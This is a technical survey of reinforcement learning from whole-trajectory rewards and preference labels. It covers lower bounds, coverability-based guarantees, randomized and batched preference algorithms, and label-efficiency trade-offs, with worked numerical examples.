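Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove this with a two-step problem whose dynamics the learner knows. The learner has a list of N unit vectors in d dimensions, or directions, any two of which have an inner product of at most 2/3. One of them, v, is the hidden target. In the first step the learner picks a direction a, which takes it to a state labelled with that direction. Its action in the second step has no effect. The rewards are

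first step: ⅓[ ReLU(⟨a, v⟩ − ⅔) + ⟨a, v⟩ + 1 ],

second step: ⅓[ 1 − ⟨a, v⟩ ],

where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each reward is a generalised linear function, meaning that it applies a fixed monotone curve to a linear score. In the total, the linear parts cancel and only the ReLU term and a constant remain.

| ⟨a, v⟩ | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
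| −0.2 | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.667 |
| 1 (a = v) | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

A learner that sees the second reward can estimate v by linear regression and find a policy within ε of the best in on the order of d²/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. If it sees only the total, every direction except v gives the same average, so trying a wrong direction doesn't help it decide which to try next. This is a bandit problem with a ReLU reward, one of the classes whose eluder dimension is exponential.

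The list can contain 1.5^(d/2) directions. Chen and colleagues prove that any algorithm that sees only totals needs a number of episodes exponential in d to come within 0.1 of the best policy with probability 3/4. For d = 200 and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is four million, while the list can contain about 4 × 10¹⁷ directions.

*Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) gives a single condition that covers most of the problems known to be learnable from per-step rewards. The condition concerns the Bellman error of a candidate value function, which is the value it predicts for a state and action minus the sum of that step's reward and the best value it predicts for the next state. The ReLU problems satisfy this condition, but the guarantee doesn't apply to a learner that sees only total rewards, because it cannot measure the Bellman error directly without knowing the reward for each step.

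### Why a comparison does no better

A learner that knew the exact totals of both trajectories could generate the preference label itself by flipping a coin with the bias given by the BTL model, so the label contains no information about v beyond those totals. Exact totals would reveal v as soon as the learner tried it, but each episode tests at most two directions. If v is equally likely to be any of the N directions, the learner needs about 3N/8 episodes to succeed with probability 3/4, which is 1.5 × 10¹⁷ episodes for d = 200.

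With labels the search takes even longer. A comparison of two wrong directions is a fair coin flip. If the scores equal the totals, v beats a wrong direction only 52.8% of the time, and the learner needs about 1,300 comparisons of the same pair before its lead over 50% is twice the standard error. A more decisive judge would reduce the number of comparisons needed to test each direction, but not the number of directions to test. The flatness of the logistic curve does not cause this difficulty, since no two scores differ by more than 1/9 and κ is barely above 4.

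### A condition on the environment

Chen and colleagues also prove a positive result that doesn't restrict the form of the rewards. It relies on coverability, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2022. Let d_h^π(s,a) be the probability that policy π visits state s and takes action a at step h. Then

C_cov = min over μ₁, …, μ_H of max over h, π, s and a of d_h^π(s,a)/μ_h(s,a),

where each μ_h is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. If C_cov is small, one fixed distribution for each step gives reasonable weight to everything that any policy is likely to visit.

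Suppose an agent has ten actions and sees one of a million camera images at each step, and its actions don't affect which image comes next. Spreading each image's probability evenly over the ten actions gives a ratio of at most 10, so C_cov is at most 10 despite the million states. Now suppose the agent makes 20 binary choices and every sequence of choices leads to its own state. For each of the 2²⁰ state-action pairs at the last step, some policy reaches it with certainty, so C_cov is about a million.

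The learner also needs a class F of candidate value functions and a class R of candidate reward functions. The policies in the definition of C_cov are the greedy policies of the functions in F, so C_cov never exceeds the number of these policies. The theorem makes two assumptions about the classes:

- **Realizability.** R contains the true reward function, and F contains Q*, the expected total reward from taking an action and acting optimally afterwards.
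- **Bellman completeness.** For every reward function r in R and value function f in F, a helper class G contains the function r_h(s,a) + E[max f_{h+1}(s′,a′)], where the maximum is over the next action a′ and the expectation over the next state s′.

Completeness is harder to satisfy than realizability. Adding functions to F or R can never break realizability, but completeness then requires G to contain more functions.

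Completeness is required because random transitions distort the squared Bellman error. Suppose the first step gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state with value 0 or a state with value 1. The correct value function predicts 0.5 for the first step, which is off by 0.5 whichever state follows, so its average squared error is 0.25. A wrong value function that predicts 0.5 for the first step and 0.25 and 0.75 for the two states has a lower total error of 0.125, with 0.0625 from each step. To correct for this, the algorithm subtracts the smallest error that any function in G achieves for the same next-state values. Under completeness, this removes exactly the part due to chance, leaving an error of 0 for the correct function and 0.0625 for the wrong one.

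### Choosing values and rewards together

The basic version of the algorithm assumes that the learner sees the total reward and that this total is at most 1.

1. It chooses the value function f and reward function r that maximise λf₁(s₁) − L_B(f, r) − L_R(r). Here f₁(s₁) is the value that f predicts for the start of the episode. L_R is the squared error of r on past totals, and L_B is the corrected Bellman error of f, with r supplying the missing per-step rewards.
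2. It takes the greedy policy π for f. For each h from 1 to H, it runs one episode that follows π for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest.
3. It adds the trajectories and totals to the data. After the last round, it outputs one of the greedy policies at random.

The two losses serve the same purpose as a confidence set. They penalize pairs that fit the data badly but don't exclude them, and λ sets how much predicted value can offset a poor fit.

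Switching to the reference policy helps with credit assignment. If one run switches after h − 1 steps and another after h, their expected totals differ only because of the action at step h, so the difference measures how much π gains over the reference policy at that step. The gains at all H steps add up to π's total gain over the reference policy.

The number of episodes sufficient for a policy within ε of the best is of order

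C_cov·H³·log N_c/ε², up to logarithmic factors,

where N_c is the largest covering number among the three classes. The rate for the same problem with per-step rewards is better only by a factor of about H, so in an environment with small coverability, seeing only the total costs little.

In deterministic environments, realizability of Q* is enough, and the learner needs neither completeness nor a reward model. The reward for each step equals Q*(s_h,a_h) minus the best value in the next state, so any candidate value function also predicts a trajectory's total reward, and the learner can fit it directly to the totals. The power of H in the bound rises from 3 to 4, but the learner no longer has to run the switched policies.

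### Replacing totals with labels

For preferences, Chen and colleagues compare each switched run with a run of the reference policy and replace the squared error L_R with the logistic loss. (Their pseudocode takes both trajectories from the switched policy, but the proof requires the second to come from the reference policy.) They also change the first term of the objective to λ[f₁(s₁) − V̂_ref(r)], where V̂_ref(r) is the average total reward that r assigns to the reference trajectories collected so far.

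Without this subtraction, the learner can get stuck on a suboptimal policy. Suppose two models fit all the labels so far. Under model 1, which is the true one, the reference policy earns 0.1 and the best policy earns 0.6. Under model 2, the reference policy earns 0.5 and a different policy is best, earning 0.7. Under both models, this second policy leads the reference by 0.2. A learner that is optimistic about total reward chooses model 2 and runs its best policy. The labels are consistent with the lead of 0.2, so they never rule out model 2. With the subtraction, the learner compares a lead of 0.5 under model 1 with a lead of 0.2 under model 2, and it tries the best policy under model 1.

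The bound keeps the same order in C_cov, H and ε, but its hidden constant depends on how decisive the judge is. In this version of the BTL model, the judge prefers the first trajectory with probability σ(β(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))), where a larger β means a more decisive judge. The proof multiplies the number of episodes by up to 4e^(2β)/β², but this factor relies on an inequality that fails for β below about 0.88. Using the exact smallest slope of σ instead gives a factor of κ²/β², which holds for every β, with κ computed over score differences of up to β. This factor is 26 for β = 1, 905 for β = 5 and 4.9 million for β = 10.

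Preferences are therefore as efficient as totals only when β is fixed and moderate. For a given judge, rescaling a long episode's total to at most 1 only moves the exponential factor from the score range into β.

### Why fitting the reward first can fail

A simpler method fits a reward function to the totals, then runs an optimistic algorithm as if the fitted rewards were real. Chen and colleagues construct a problem in which this method never finds the best policy.

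The problem has two steps, one state per step and two actions. The first action doesn't matter. Under the true reward function r₁, the first step earns 0.20, and the second step earns 0.20 for action a₁ and 0.19 for action a₂. A rival candidate, r₂, assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to a₁ and 0.39 to a₂. Both reward functions give a total of 0.39 for a₂. The totals differ only for a₁, which earns 0.40 under r₁ and 0.38 under r₂.

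The last two columns of the table show the squared Bellman error of each of the four candidate value functions for an episode that ends with a₂.

| Value function | Predicted total | Better second action | Error under r₁ | Error under r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ (correct) | 0.40 | a₁ | 0 | 0.08 |
| Q₂ | 0.20 | a₁ | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Q₃ | 0.59 | a₂ | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Q₄ | 0.39 | a₂ | 0.08 | 0 |

The optimistic algorithm in the second stage is GOLF, which Jin and colleagues designed for per-step rewards. It keeps the value functions whose error is below a threshold and follows the one that predicts the highest total. While the learner has tried only a₂, both reward functions fit the totals equally well. Suppose the fitting procedure returns r₂. Whenever Q₁ or Q₂ is in the confidence set, Q₃ is too, because its error is no larger, and it predicts a higher total than either. The learner thus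 follows Q₃, or Q₄ once it has excluded Q₃, and both choose a₂. It never tries a₁ and loses 0.01 in every episode. (The published proof misstates the error of Q₂, but the correct value, a tie with Q₃, is enough.)

The example requires the tie between r₁ and r₂ to be resolved in favor of r₂ every time; a procedure that always returned r₁ would succeed. Noise in the totals would not break the tie, because both functions make the same predictions for a₂. The method's weakness is that the learner is optimistic about values but treats a guess about the rewards as fact.

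The joint method avoids this by considering every combination of a value function and a reward function. Only two combinations have no error: Q₁ with r₁, which predicts a total of 0.40, and Q₄ with r₂, which predicts 0.39. After enough episodes, the penalties on the other combinations outweigh their higher predictions, and the learner follows Q₁ and tries a₁. The resulting total of 0.40 supports r₁, whereas a total of 0.38 would have ruled it out.

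### A regret bound for general classes

The coverability result concerns only the final policy. *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves a regret bound of order √T for preference feedback with general function classes, using an algorithm called Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning (RTPQ). The bound depends on a new measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension (DEED), which accounts for feedback that is both comparative and limited to whole trajectories.

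In linear MDPs with d features, the DEED is of order dH. The regret is then of order

dH√T · max(H^(3/2), κ), up to logarithmic factors.

The paper defines κ as the inverse of the constant used here, so its formula has 1/κ where this report has κ. If the total score of an episode is at most 1, κ is 5.1, and H^(3/2) is larger than κ for episodes of three or more steps. If every step can add 1 to the score, κ is larger than H^(3/2) at every episode length, and the bound grows exponentially with H.

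Earlier bounds grow more slowly with κ than RTPQ's but faster with d. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues quote a bound of d³√(κT) for Wu and Sun's 2023 randomised algorithm for linear MDPs, and give √(κd³T) for their own algorithm. With ten features and κ = 150, and leaving out factors of H, the coefficient of √T is 1,500 for RTPQ, about 12,000 for Wu and Sun's algorithm and about 390 for Schlaginhaufen and colleagues'. RTPQ improves on Wu and Sun's bound when κ is below d⁴, which is 10,000 here. Its main advance is generality, since the same analysis also recovers the best known rates for dueling bandits and for learning from total rewards.

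### Infinitely many features

Linear models can need very many features, sometimes as many as there are states. Pavlovic and colleagues replace the finite list of features with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. A kernel corresponds to infinitely many features with decreasing weights, called eigenvalues. They assume that the jth eigenvalue is at most a constant times j^(−β_p) for some β_p > 1, so a larger β_p means fewer features matter. For Matérn kernels, β_p = 1 + 2ν/d, where ν is the smoothness of the kernel and d is now the number of coordinates that describe a state-action pair. The per-step rewards and the transition probabilities must be linear in the kernel's features, with bounded norms.

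Their algorithm, PROSTO, learns rewards from the labels by logistic regression and next-state values from the observed transitions by ridge regression. It combines the two by working backwards from the last step, and it adds random noise to the reward estimates so that its two policies explore. Over K episodes, the regret is at most of order

κ · max( H^(5/2)·K^(1 − (β_p − 1)²/(2β_p(β_p + 1))), H³·K^(1 − (β_p − 1)/(2(β_p + 1))) ),

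up to logarithmic factors. For long runs the first expression is the larger one. The next table shows what its exponent means for a kernel with smoothness ν = 5.

| Coordinates | β_p | Regret grows like | Extra episodes needed to halve the average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | K^0.70 | 10 times as many |
| 10 | 2 | K^0.92 | 4,096 times as many |
| 40 | 1.25 | K^0.99 | about 10²⁷ times as many |

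If regret were of order √K, four times as many episodes would be enough. The average regret under PROSTO goes to zero for every β_p > 1, but with 40 coordinates the guarantee is not useful in practice.

The slow rates come from the covering numbers of the value functions. At each step, the learner fits a regression to its own estimate of the next step's values. This estimate depends on the same data, so the learner's confidence intervals must hold for every value function the algorithm might produce. In linear problems, the logarithm of the covering number grows only logarithmically as the cover gets finer, so even a very fine cover adds little to the width of the intervals. With a kernel, Pavlovic and colleagues' bound on this logarithm can grow like (1/ε)^(4/(β_p − 1)) at scale ε. At that rate, halving ε multiplies the bound by 16 for β_p = 2 and by 65,536 for β_p = 1.25.

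Pavlovic and colleagues limit the growth by regularising heavily, which keeps the fitted functions small. With β_p = 2, the regularisation weight grows like K^(2/3). They also choose a fairly coarse cover and accept the approximation error. The exploration noise is also a problem, because a randomly drawn function is, with probability 1, too rough to belong to the kernel's function class. The proof deals with this by showing that the drawn function is very likely to lie close to a function in the class.

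With per-step rewards, the best known methods for kernel problems divide the space into small regions and fit a simple model in each. Pavlovic and colleagues argue that this doesn't work when feedback covers whole trajectories, because random transitions prevent the learner from knowing in advance which regions a trajectory will pass through. It is not known whether another method could achieve a better rate.

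### The guarantees and the ReLU problems

The ReLU problems satisfy realizability, and their function classes are small, since log N is only about 0.2d. The positive results are consistent with the lower bound because each also depends on a quantity that becomes very large in high dimensions.

| Guarantee | Main condition | What happens in high dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| PbOP | Small eluder dimension for functions of whole trajectories | The dimension is of order N |
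| Chen and colleagues | Small coverability, with realizability and completeness | C_cov is at least N |
| Mao and colleagues | Small DEED | The DEED must be exponential in d |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Rewards and transitions that are smooth for their number of coordinates | The exponent of K approaches 1 |

For PbOP, almost every direction counts as a surprise, as in the earlier example of 100 trajectories of which at most one scores 1. Coverability is large because, for each direction, some policy always chooses it, while any distribution gives at least one of the N directions a probability of at most 1/N. DEED cannot be small, because a learner could then succeed in polynomially many episodes, which the lower bound rules out.

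For kernels with fixed ν and a large number of coordinates d, the average regret after T episodes shrinks at a rate of about T^(−(ν/d)²). Reaching an average regret of ε therefore takes on the order of (1/ε)^((d/ν)²) episodes, which is again exponential in the dimension.

Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. Their bound supports this for linear MDPs with short episodes and a moderate κ. The conclusion is false in general if the numerical rewards are observed at every step, because the ReLU problems are easy with such rewards but exponentially hard with labels on whole trajectories.

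The separation arises from adding up rewards across steps, so it does not arise in one-step problems. For these, Ben Yahmed and colleagues extend the analysis of GINOP to general reward classes. The leading term of the regret is of order √(d_σ·T·log N), where N is a covering number and d_σ is a version of the eluder dimension that accounts for the local slope of the logistic curve. They conclude that preferences are as efficient as direct rewards. However, d_σ measures the class of score differences, which can be much harder to learn than the scores themselves, as in the earlier example with 100 nearly constant reward functions.

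## Can the algorithms be run with limited computation and few labels?

The bounds so far are in terms of episodes and don't account for computing time. LPbRL has to find the two policies in Π_t with the largest width between them, and this search is hard even in very small environments with known dynamics. LPbRL also requires a label in every episode, even when the label is predictable.

### Why the search is hard

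LPbRL keeps a policy only if it passes a test against every other policy. In the five-step environment with two states and two actions, the 1,024 deterministic Markov policies form about half a million pairs. The same environment has 2⁶⁸² deterministic history-dependent policies, too many for any computer to list.

If the objective is a sum of per-step rewards, the learner can plan without a list of policies by ignoring the past and working backwards from the last step. This method, dynamic programming, can maximise the estimated score ⟨φ(π), ŵ⟩ when the features add up over steps, but it cannot maximise the width ‖φ(π¹) − φ(π²)‖_{V⁻¹}. Squaring the width produces products of features from different steps, so the best action at step 5 can depend on the action at step 2.

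These products can encode the maximum-cut problem, which asks for the division of a graph's vertices into two groups that separates the most edges. Take an environment with no randomness, one state per step and two actions, +1 and −1, and let feature h be the action at step h. Draw a graph whose vertices are the steps, with three edges at each vertex. For every edge, suppose the learner has compared two trajectories that differ only at the edge's two steps, where one has +1 at both and the other has −1 at both. The learner knows something about the sum of the two steps' weights but nothing about their difference. The widest pair therefore has opposite actions at the two ends of as many edges as possible, and with strong enough regularisation, finding it is exactly the maximum-cut problem. Maximum cut is NP-hard, so an algorithm that is fast in every case is very unlikely to exist.

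Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, crediting Efroni and colleagues' 2021 paper on trajectory feedback, note that the width is a convex function of how often a policy visits each state-action pair, and that maximising convex functions is NP-hard in general. Fixing one of the two policies doesn't help, because the optimistic estimate of the other policy's lead over it still contains the norm.

### Drawing a reward instead of searching

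Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), replaces the search with a random draw. It assumes that scores are sums of linear per-step rewards. In episode t, RPO does the following:

1. It fits ŵ_t to the labels by logistic regression.
2. It draws a parameter w̃_t from a Gaussian distribution with mean ŵ_t and covariance γ_t²V_t⁻¹, where γ_t is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid, of order √κ.
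3. It uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy π_t for the rewards given by w̃_t.
4. It runs π_t and the previous policy π_{t−1}, and asks which trajectory is better.

In the earlier example, policies A, B and C have estimated scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and V = diag(100, 4). With γ = 1, the drawn scores of A and B have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. B has the highest score in 42% of draws, and A in nearly all the others. About half of all episodes therefore compare A with B, which is the comparison LPbRL would choose. The other half compare a policy with itself, which gives no information about the difference between A and B. If the estimates don't change, LPbRL drops B once the width of the pair falls below 0.1. At that point, random draws still select B 16% of the time.

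Using the previous policy as the opponent limits the regret because every policy appears once as the new policy and once as the opponent. The total regret is therefore about the same as if only the new policies counted. The opponent is also fixed before the draw, which the proof requires.

### Why a random draw is optimistic often enough

Let J(w) be the largest lead over π_{t−1} that any policy would have if w were the true parameter. J is convex because it is the maximum of the policies' leads, each of which is linear in w. Over the confidence ellipsoid, J reaches its maximum at some boundary point w̄. By convexity, J is also at least J(w̄) everywhere on the side of the tangent plane at w̄ away from the ellipsoid.

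The Gaussian has a standard deviation of one radius in every direction, so w̃_t lands beyond the plane with probability 16%, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1. This probability doesn't depend on the number of features. If w* is in the ellipsoid, the lead that π_t has under such a draw is at least the best policy's true lead, up to planning error. About one episode in six is therefore optimistic. The proof bounds the loss from the other episodes by the uncertainty of the pairs played, divided by this probability. (It uses a looser lower bound of 8.6%, which adds a factor of about 12.)

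Using a random draw instead of optimism increases the regret bound by a factor of √d. A Gaussian draw in d dimensions typically lies about √d radii from its centre, so with 100 features it is about ten radii away. Optimism moves the parameter by at most one radius, in the direction that raises the estimated value, while a random draw moves it in all directions. RPO's regret is of order √(κd³T), compared with √κ·d√T for optimism with the same ellipsoid. With ten features, RPO's bound is about three times as large, and guaranteeing a given average regret takes ten times as many episodes.

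The regret bound also leaves out any episodes used in the third step. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume a routine that returns a policy within 1/√T of the best for any reward parameter. In an unknown environment, a routine that learned from scratch would typically need on the order of T episodes to reach that accuracy, or T² episodes over T rounds. The learner could instead explore the environment once, without rewards, and reuse the data for every draw. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that this is efficient in theory but that practical systems don't work this way.

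### Polynomial time without a planning routine

Wu and Sun's algorithm in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* needs no such routine in linear MDPs. No earlier algorithm for this problem had both sublinear worst-case regret and polynomial running time, even in environments with small tables of states and actions. The algorithm draws a noisy reward parameter in the same way as RPO. It then works backwards through the steps, fits each step's future value by least squares and adds Gaussian noise to each fit. Where the data are too sparse, the fitted value could be far too large, so the algorithm replaces it with the largest possible future reward.

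With trajectory features of norm at most 1, the regret is of order

d³H^(5/2)·√((κ + W²)T) + d^(17/2)·H^(11/2)·(κ + W²)^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors.

The running time is polynomial, but the second term can be very large. With ten features, five steps, κ = 150 and W = 5, it is about 5 × 10¹⁵, so it alone exceeds 1 per episode until about that many episodes have passed.

For general function classes, Wu and Sun sample reward functions and transition models from a Bayesian posterior. This makes it easier to choose policies, but the posterior is hard to compute, so implementations have to approximate it. Their method also allows scores that are not sums over steps, but planning with such scores is hard even when the score function is known.

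### When only the final policy matters

As with LPbRL, a policy drawn at random from those played has an expected shortfall equal to the average regret. For RPO, the average regret is of order √(κd³/T), which reaches ε after about κd³/ε² episodes. With ten features, κ = 150 and ε = 0.1, this is 15 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Some policies can be bad even when the average shortfall is low. If the expected shortfall is ε/10, Markov's inequality implies that the chosen policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 90%, but reaching ε/10 takes 100 times as many episodes as reaching ε.

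A second version of RPO avoids this loss by exploring without regard to regret, so the policies it plays along the way can be very poor. It centres the Gaussian at zero instead of at ŵ_t, so the drawn rewards are large only in uncertain directions. With probability at least 16%, the resulting policy's width relative to π_{t−1} is at least about 1/√d of the largest width any policy could achieve. The draw thus solves the NP-hard problem approximately, with the same √d factor as before. The final policy is the best one for the average of the estimates ŵ_t. With probability 1 − δ, it is within ε of the best after order κd³/ε² episodes, with only logarithmic dependence on δ.

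Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, also aim only for a good final policy, but their learner starts with N labelled comparisons from an earlier dataset. They took the idea for their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), from top-two Thompson sampling, a method for identifying the best of several options. In each episode, PSPL draws two models from the posterior and compares their best policies, as does the dueling posterior sampling of Novoseller and colleagues. At the end it returns the best policy for the most probable model. The judge follows the BTL model with two further parameters, one for how decisive the judge is and one for how closely the judge's own reward vector matches the true one.

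Their theorem bounds the final policy's shortfall after K online episodes by order √(|S|²|A|H³/K), multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially as N grows. As stated, the theorem cannot hold in general, because it has no condition on which trajectories the old dataset covers. Suppose a one-step problem has 100 actions and all the old labels compare the same two. With enough of these labels, the bound is close to zero after a single online episode, yet the learner has no information about at least 96 of the actions. The bound is also no larger for a judge who knows the true rewards but chooses almost at random.

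The experiments are therefore better evidence for PSPL than the theorem is. They approximate the posterior because it has no closed form with logistic labels. The learner randomly drops 25% of the online comparisons and 40% of the old ones, shifts the prior at random, refits the model, and treats the result as a posterior sample.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested this version in RiverSwim, where the agent must swim against a current to reach the large reward, and MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A simulated judge supplied the labels, including 1,000 old ones. Over five runs, PSPL outperformed both LPbRL and dueling posterior sampling. LPbRL received none of the old labels, so comparing it with PSPL doesn't separate the effect of the exploration method from that of the extra data. The comparison with dueling posterior sampling, which did receive them,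 is fairer. Regret fell as the judge became more decisive or better informed, and as the old dataset grew.

They also applied PSPL to image generation with Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between pairs of images, and treated each image's generation process as a trajectory. PSPL's sample images scored higher than those from dueling posterior sampling, but the scores came from an estimated reward function. They left LPbRL out because it requires so much computation.

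### Learning without a reward model

Fitting a reward model adds computing time. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, avoid fitting one with an algorithm called Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD). Like the 2020 algorithm of Xu and colleagues, BSAD works backwards from the last step and runs a dueling bandit over the actions in each state. It also stores no transition model and moves to the previous step as soon as it has identified the best action in every state.

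The judge compares two batches of M partial trajectories and always picks the batch with the higher average reward. Batches are necessary because the best action can lose most single comparisons. In the test problem, one action always earns 1. The best action earns 10 with probability 0.1 and slightly less than 1 otherwise, so it wins only 10% of single comparisons. A batch of the best action wins if it contains at least one reward of 10, which happens 34% of the time with four trajectories and 52% with seven. In the experiment, BSAD settled on a suboptimal policy with batches of two and four, and found the optimal one with large enough batches.

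The number of episodes is of order

|S||A|³H³·M·log(1/δ)/(g·p)², up to logarithmic factors.

Here g is the smallest margin by which the best action's win rate exceeds one half, and p is the highest probability with which any policy reaches the hardest-to-reach state. The bound is not exponential in H, but the theory requires batches of order D²/Δ², where D is the largest trajectory reward and Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and another. With D = 5 and Δ = 0.1, someone must look at about 5,000 partial trajectories for each label and decide without error which half has the higher average reward.

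In the same small two-step problem, BSAD learned about as well as Q-learning with visible rewards. It took 0.17 seconds on one processor, while two methods that fit a reward model took 4.6 and 5.9 seconds. These timings show the overhead of fitting rewards, but they are weak evidence about larger problems, where BSAD has to visit every state many times.

### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

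Query complexity counts labels separately from episodes. Wang and colleagues separate the two with the Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R), which sits between the judge and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm requests rewards as it would in an ordinary problem, and P2R supplies them as follows.

1. It keeps a confidence set of reward functions and a fixed trajectory τ₀ from a random policy.
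2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R checks how much the functions in the set disagree about τ's lead over τ₀.
3. If they nearly agree, it returns the predicted lead without asking the judge.
4. Otherwise the judge compares τ with τ₀ m times. P2R converts the win rate into a score difference by inverting the link function, returns it, and removes the functions that no longer fit.

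If the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards, it needs exactly as many episodes as it would with real rewards. If it tolerates errors up to g, it needs on the order of κ²d²/g² labels, where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class with an added constant. The number of labels doesn't grow with the number of episodes, because there are only about d trajectories whose rewards the learner can't predict from earlier labels.

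Two simpler approaches lack this property. Asking the judge about every trajectory makes the number of labels grow with the number of episodes. Learning the whole reward function in advance requires exploring the environment, which Wang and colleagues argue is at least as hard as the original problem.

P2R is most useful when the environment is complicated and the reward is simple. In small tabular environments where each label compares two state-action pairs, the bounds are of order H³|S||A|/ε² for episodes and κ²H²|S|²|A|²/ε² for labels. In the five-step environment, where κ = 5.1 because single rewards differ by at most 1, these bounds give about 20 times as many labels as episodes.

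The repeated comparisons are a practical weakness. Their number, m, is of order κ²d/g², or about 26,000 for ten features, κ = 5.1 and g = 0.1. The analysis treats the answers as independent, but a person shown the same two trajectories again will probably repeat the first answer. P2R also compares everything with one random trajectory, which puts many comparisons on the flat part of the curve. Wang and colleagues attribute the high label count to treating the learning algorithm as a black box. Their P-OMLE reduces the dependence on the eluder dimension but needs a label in every episode, so its label count also grows with the difficulty of learning the transitions.

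### Trading labels for regret

Wu and Sun's algorithm decides after each pair of trajectories whether to ask. It imagines drawing two reward parameters θ and θ′ from its current Gaussian distribution and computes their expected disagreement about the pair,

E|⟨φ(τ¹) − φ(τ²), θ − θ′⟩|.

The algorithm requests a label only if this expectation exceeds a threshold ε. The suggested method is to estimate the expectation from random draws, but for a Gaussian with covariance s²Σ⁻¹ it has a closed form, 1.13·s·‖φ(τ¹) − φ(τ²)‖_{Σ⁻¹}. The algorithm therefore requests labels only for pairs with large width, and never for two identical trajectories, whose width is zero.

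Skipping the other pairs adds at most order εT√d to the regret, and the number of labels is of order d⁴(κ + W²)²/ε². The table shows the trade-off for a million episodes, ignoring every factor except T and ε.

| Threshold ε | Regret | Average regret | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 100 |

In each row, the number of labels is one divided by the square of the average regret. Running more episodes without labels would not improve this. Sekhari and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for one-step problems, any algorithm with regret of order T^(1−b) needs on the order of T^(2b) labels in the worst case, which matches the table. The number of labels therefore depends on the accuracy required. The rule can't reduce the number below this limit, but it prevents the learner from asking for more labels than that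 accuracy requires.

### Labels in batches

A human judge can't easily answer a question after every episode while the learner is paused. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' second algorithm, LRPO-OD, instead collects pairs of trajectories until labelling them all would multiply the determinant of V_t by some factor, such as 2. It then sends out the whole batch, so that several people can label it in parallel. With ten features, feature differences of norm at most 1 and λ near 1, a million episodes need at most about 260 batches. (The published formula gives 166 because it omits a factor of 1.58 that accounts for imperfect selection within a batch.) Batching increases the regret bound by only a constant factor.

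Within a batch, the algorithm uses experimental design to choose which pairs to label. It repeatedly picks whichever pair increases the determinant most, and may pick the same pair more than once. It stops when the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would give, or when it has used as many labels as there are pairs.

Suppose a batch has nine pairs with a feature difference of 1 in some direction and one pair with a difference of 3 in the same direction. Labelling the large pair twice adds 2 × 9 = 18 to V_t, the same as labelling all ten pairs once. But V_t doesn't account for the logistic curve flattening at large differences. If the true weight is 1, the judge's answer on the large pair is 95% predictable, and two labels on it give only 37% of the information from labelling all ten. The selection rule tends to favour pairs with large feature differences, and the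 judge's answers on these pairs are often predictable.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithms on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, using synthetic labels generated from the environment's built-in reward function. In each of 30 rounds, the learner trained a policy with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and collected five pairs of 150-step trajectories, so a run used at most 150 labels. Over ten runs, RPO and two batched versions, with and without experimental design, all performed about as well as PPO trained on 4.9 million true reward values. The batched version with experimental design, LRPO-OD, reached the highest reward and used the fewest labels.

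The learner used few labels but more simulation than the baseline. It made 30 PPO updates in each of 30 rounds, 900 in total, compared with 50 for the baseline. If each update used the same amount of data, the learner took about 88 million environment steps, 18 times as many as the baseline. This hardly matters in a fast simulator, and all 30 rounds took less than three minutes on one machine. On a physical robot, collecting that many steps could be a far greater burden than collecting the labels.

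The runs also used a much smaller exploration radius than the theory requires. It grew roughly like log t and omitted the factor √κ, which would be about e⁷⁵ if each of the 150 steps could add 1 to the score, so the success with 150 labels doesn't test the regret bound. The experiment didn't include a version that followed the estimate ŵ_t without random draws, so it doesn't show how much the exploration contributed.

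## Is deliberate optimism necessary?

Most of the algorithms so far make the learner explore deliberately, through an uncertainty bonus, a set of contenders or a random draw. A greedy learner just follows its current estimate. This is simpler and faster to compute, but a few unlucky outcomes can make the learner permanently abandon the better of two policies.

Suppose policies A and B each always produce the same trajectory, and B beats A 60% of the time, so B scores 0.41 more. The learner compares them five times and from then on runs the winner against itself. With probability 32%, A wins at least three comparisons. The labels are then random, because they compare identical trajectories, so the learner never switches to B and loses 0.41 in every episode. Averaged over both outcomes, regret grows by about 0.13 per episode, which is linear in T. An optimistic learner would keep comparing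 A with B, because five labels are too few to rule out that B is better.

### Training language models

In language-model training, the prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the whole response is the trajectory. Developers usually don't maximise reward alone. They use KL regularisation, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from a starting policy π_ref, as in Li and Yan's objective:

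J_β(π) = E_π[ r(τ) − β log( π(τ)/π_ref(τ) ) ].

As before, the best policy gives each response to a prompt a probability proportional to π_ref(τ)·e^(r(τ)/β).

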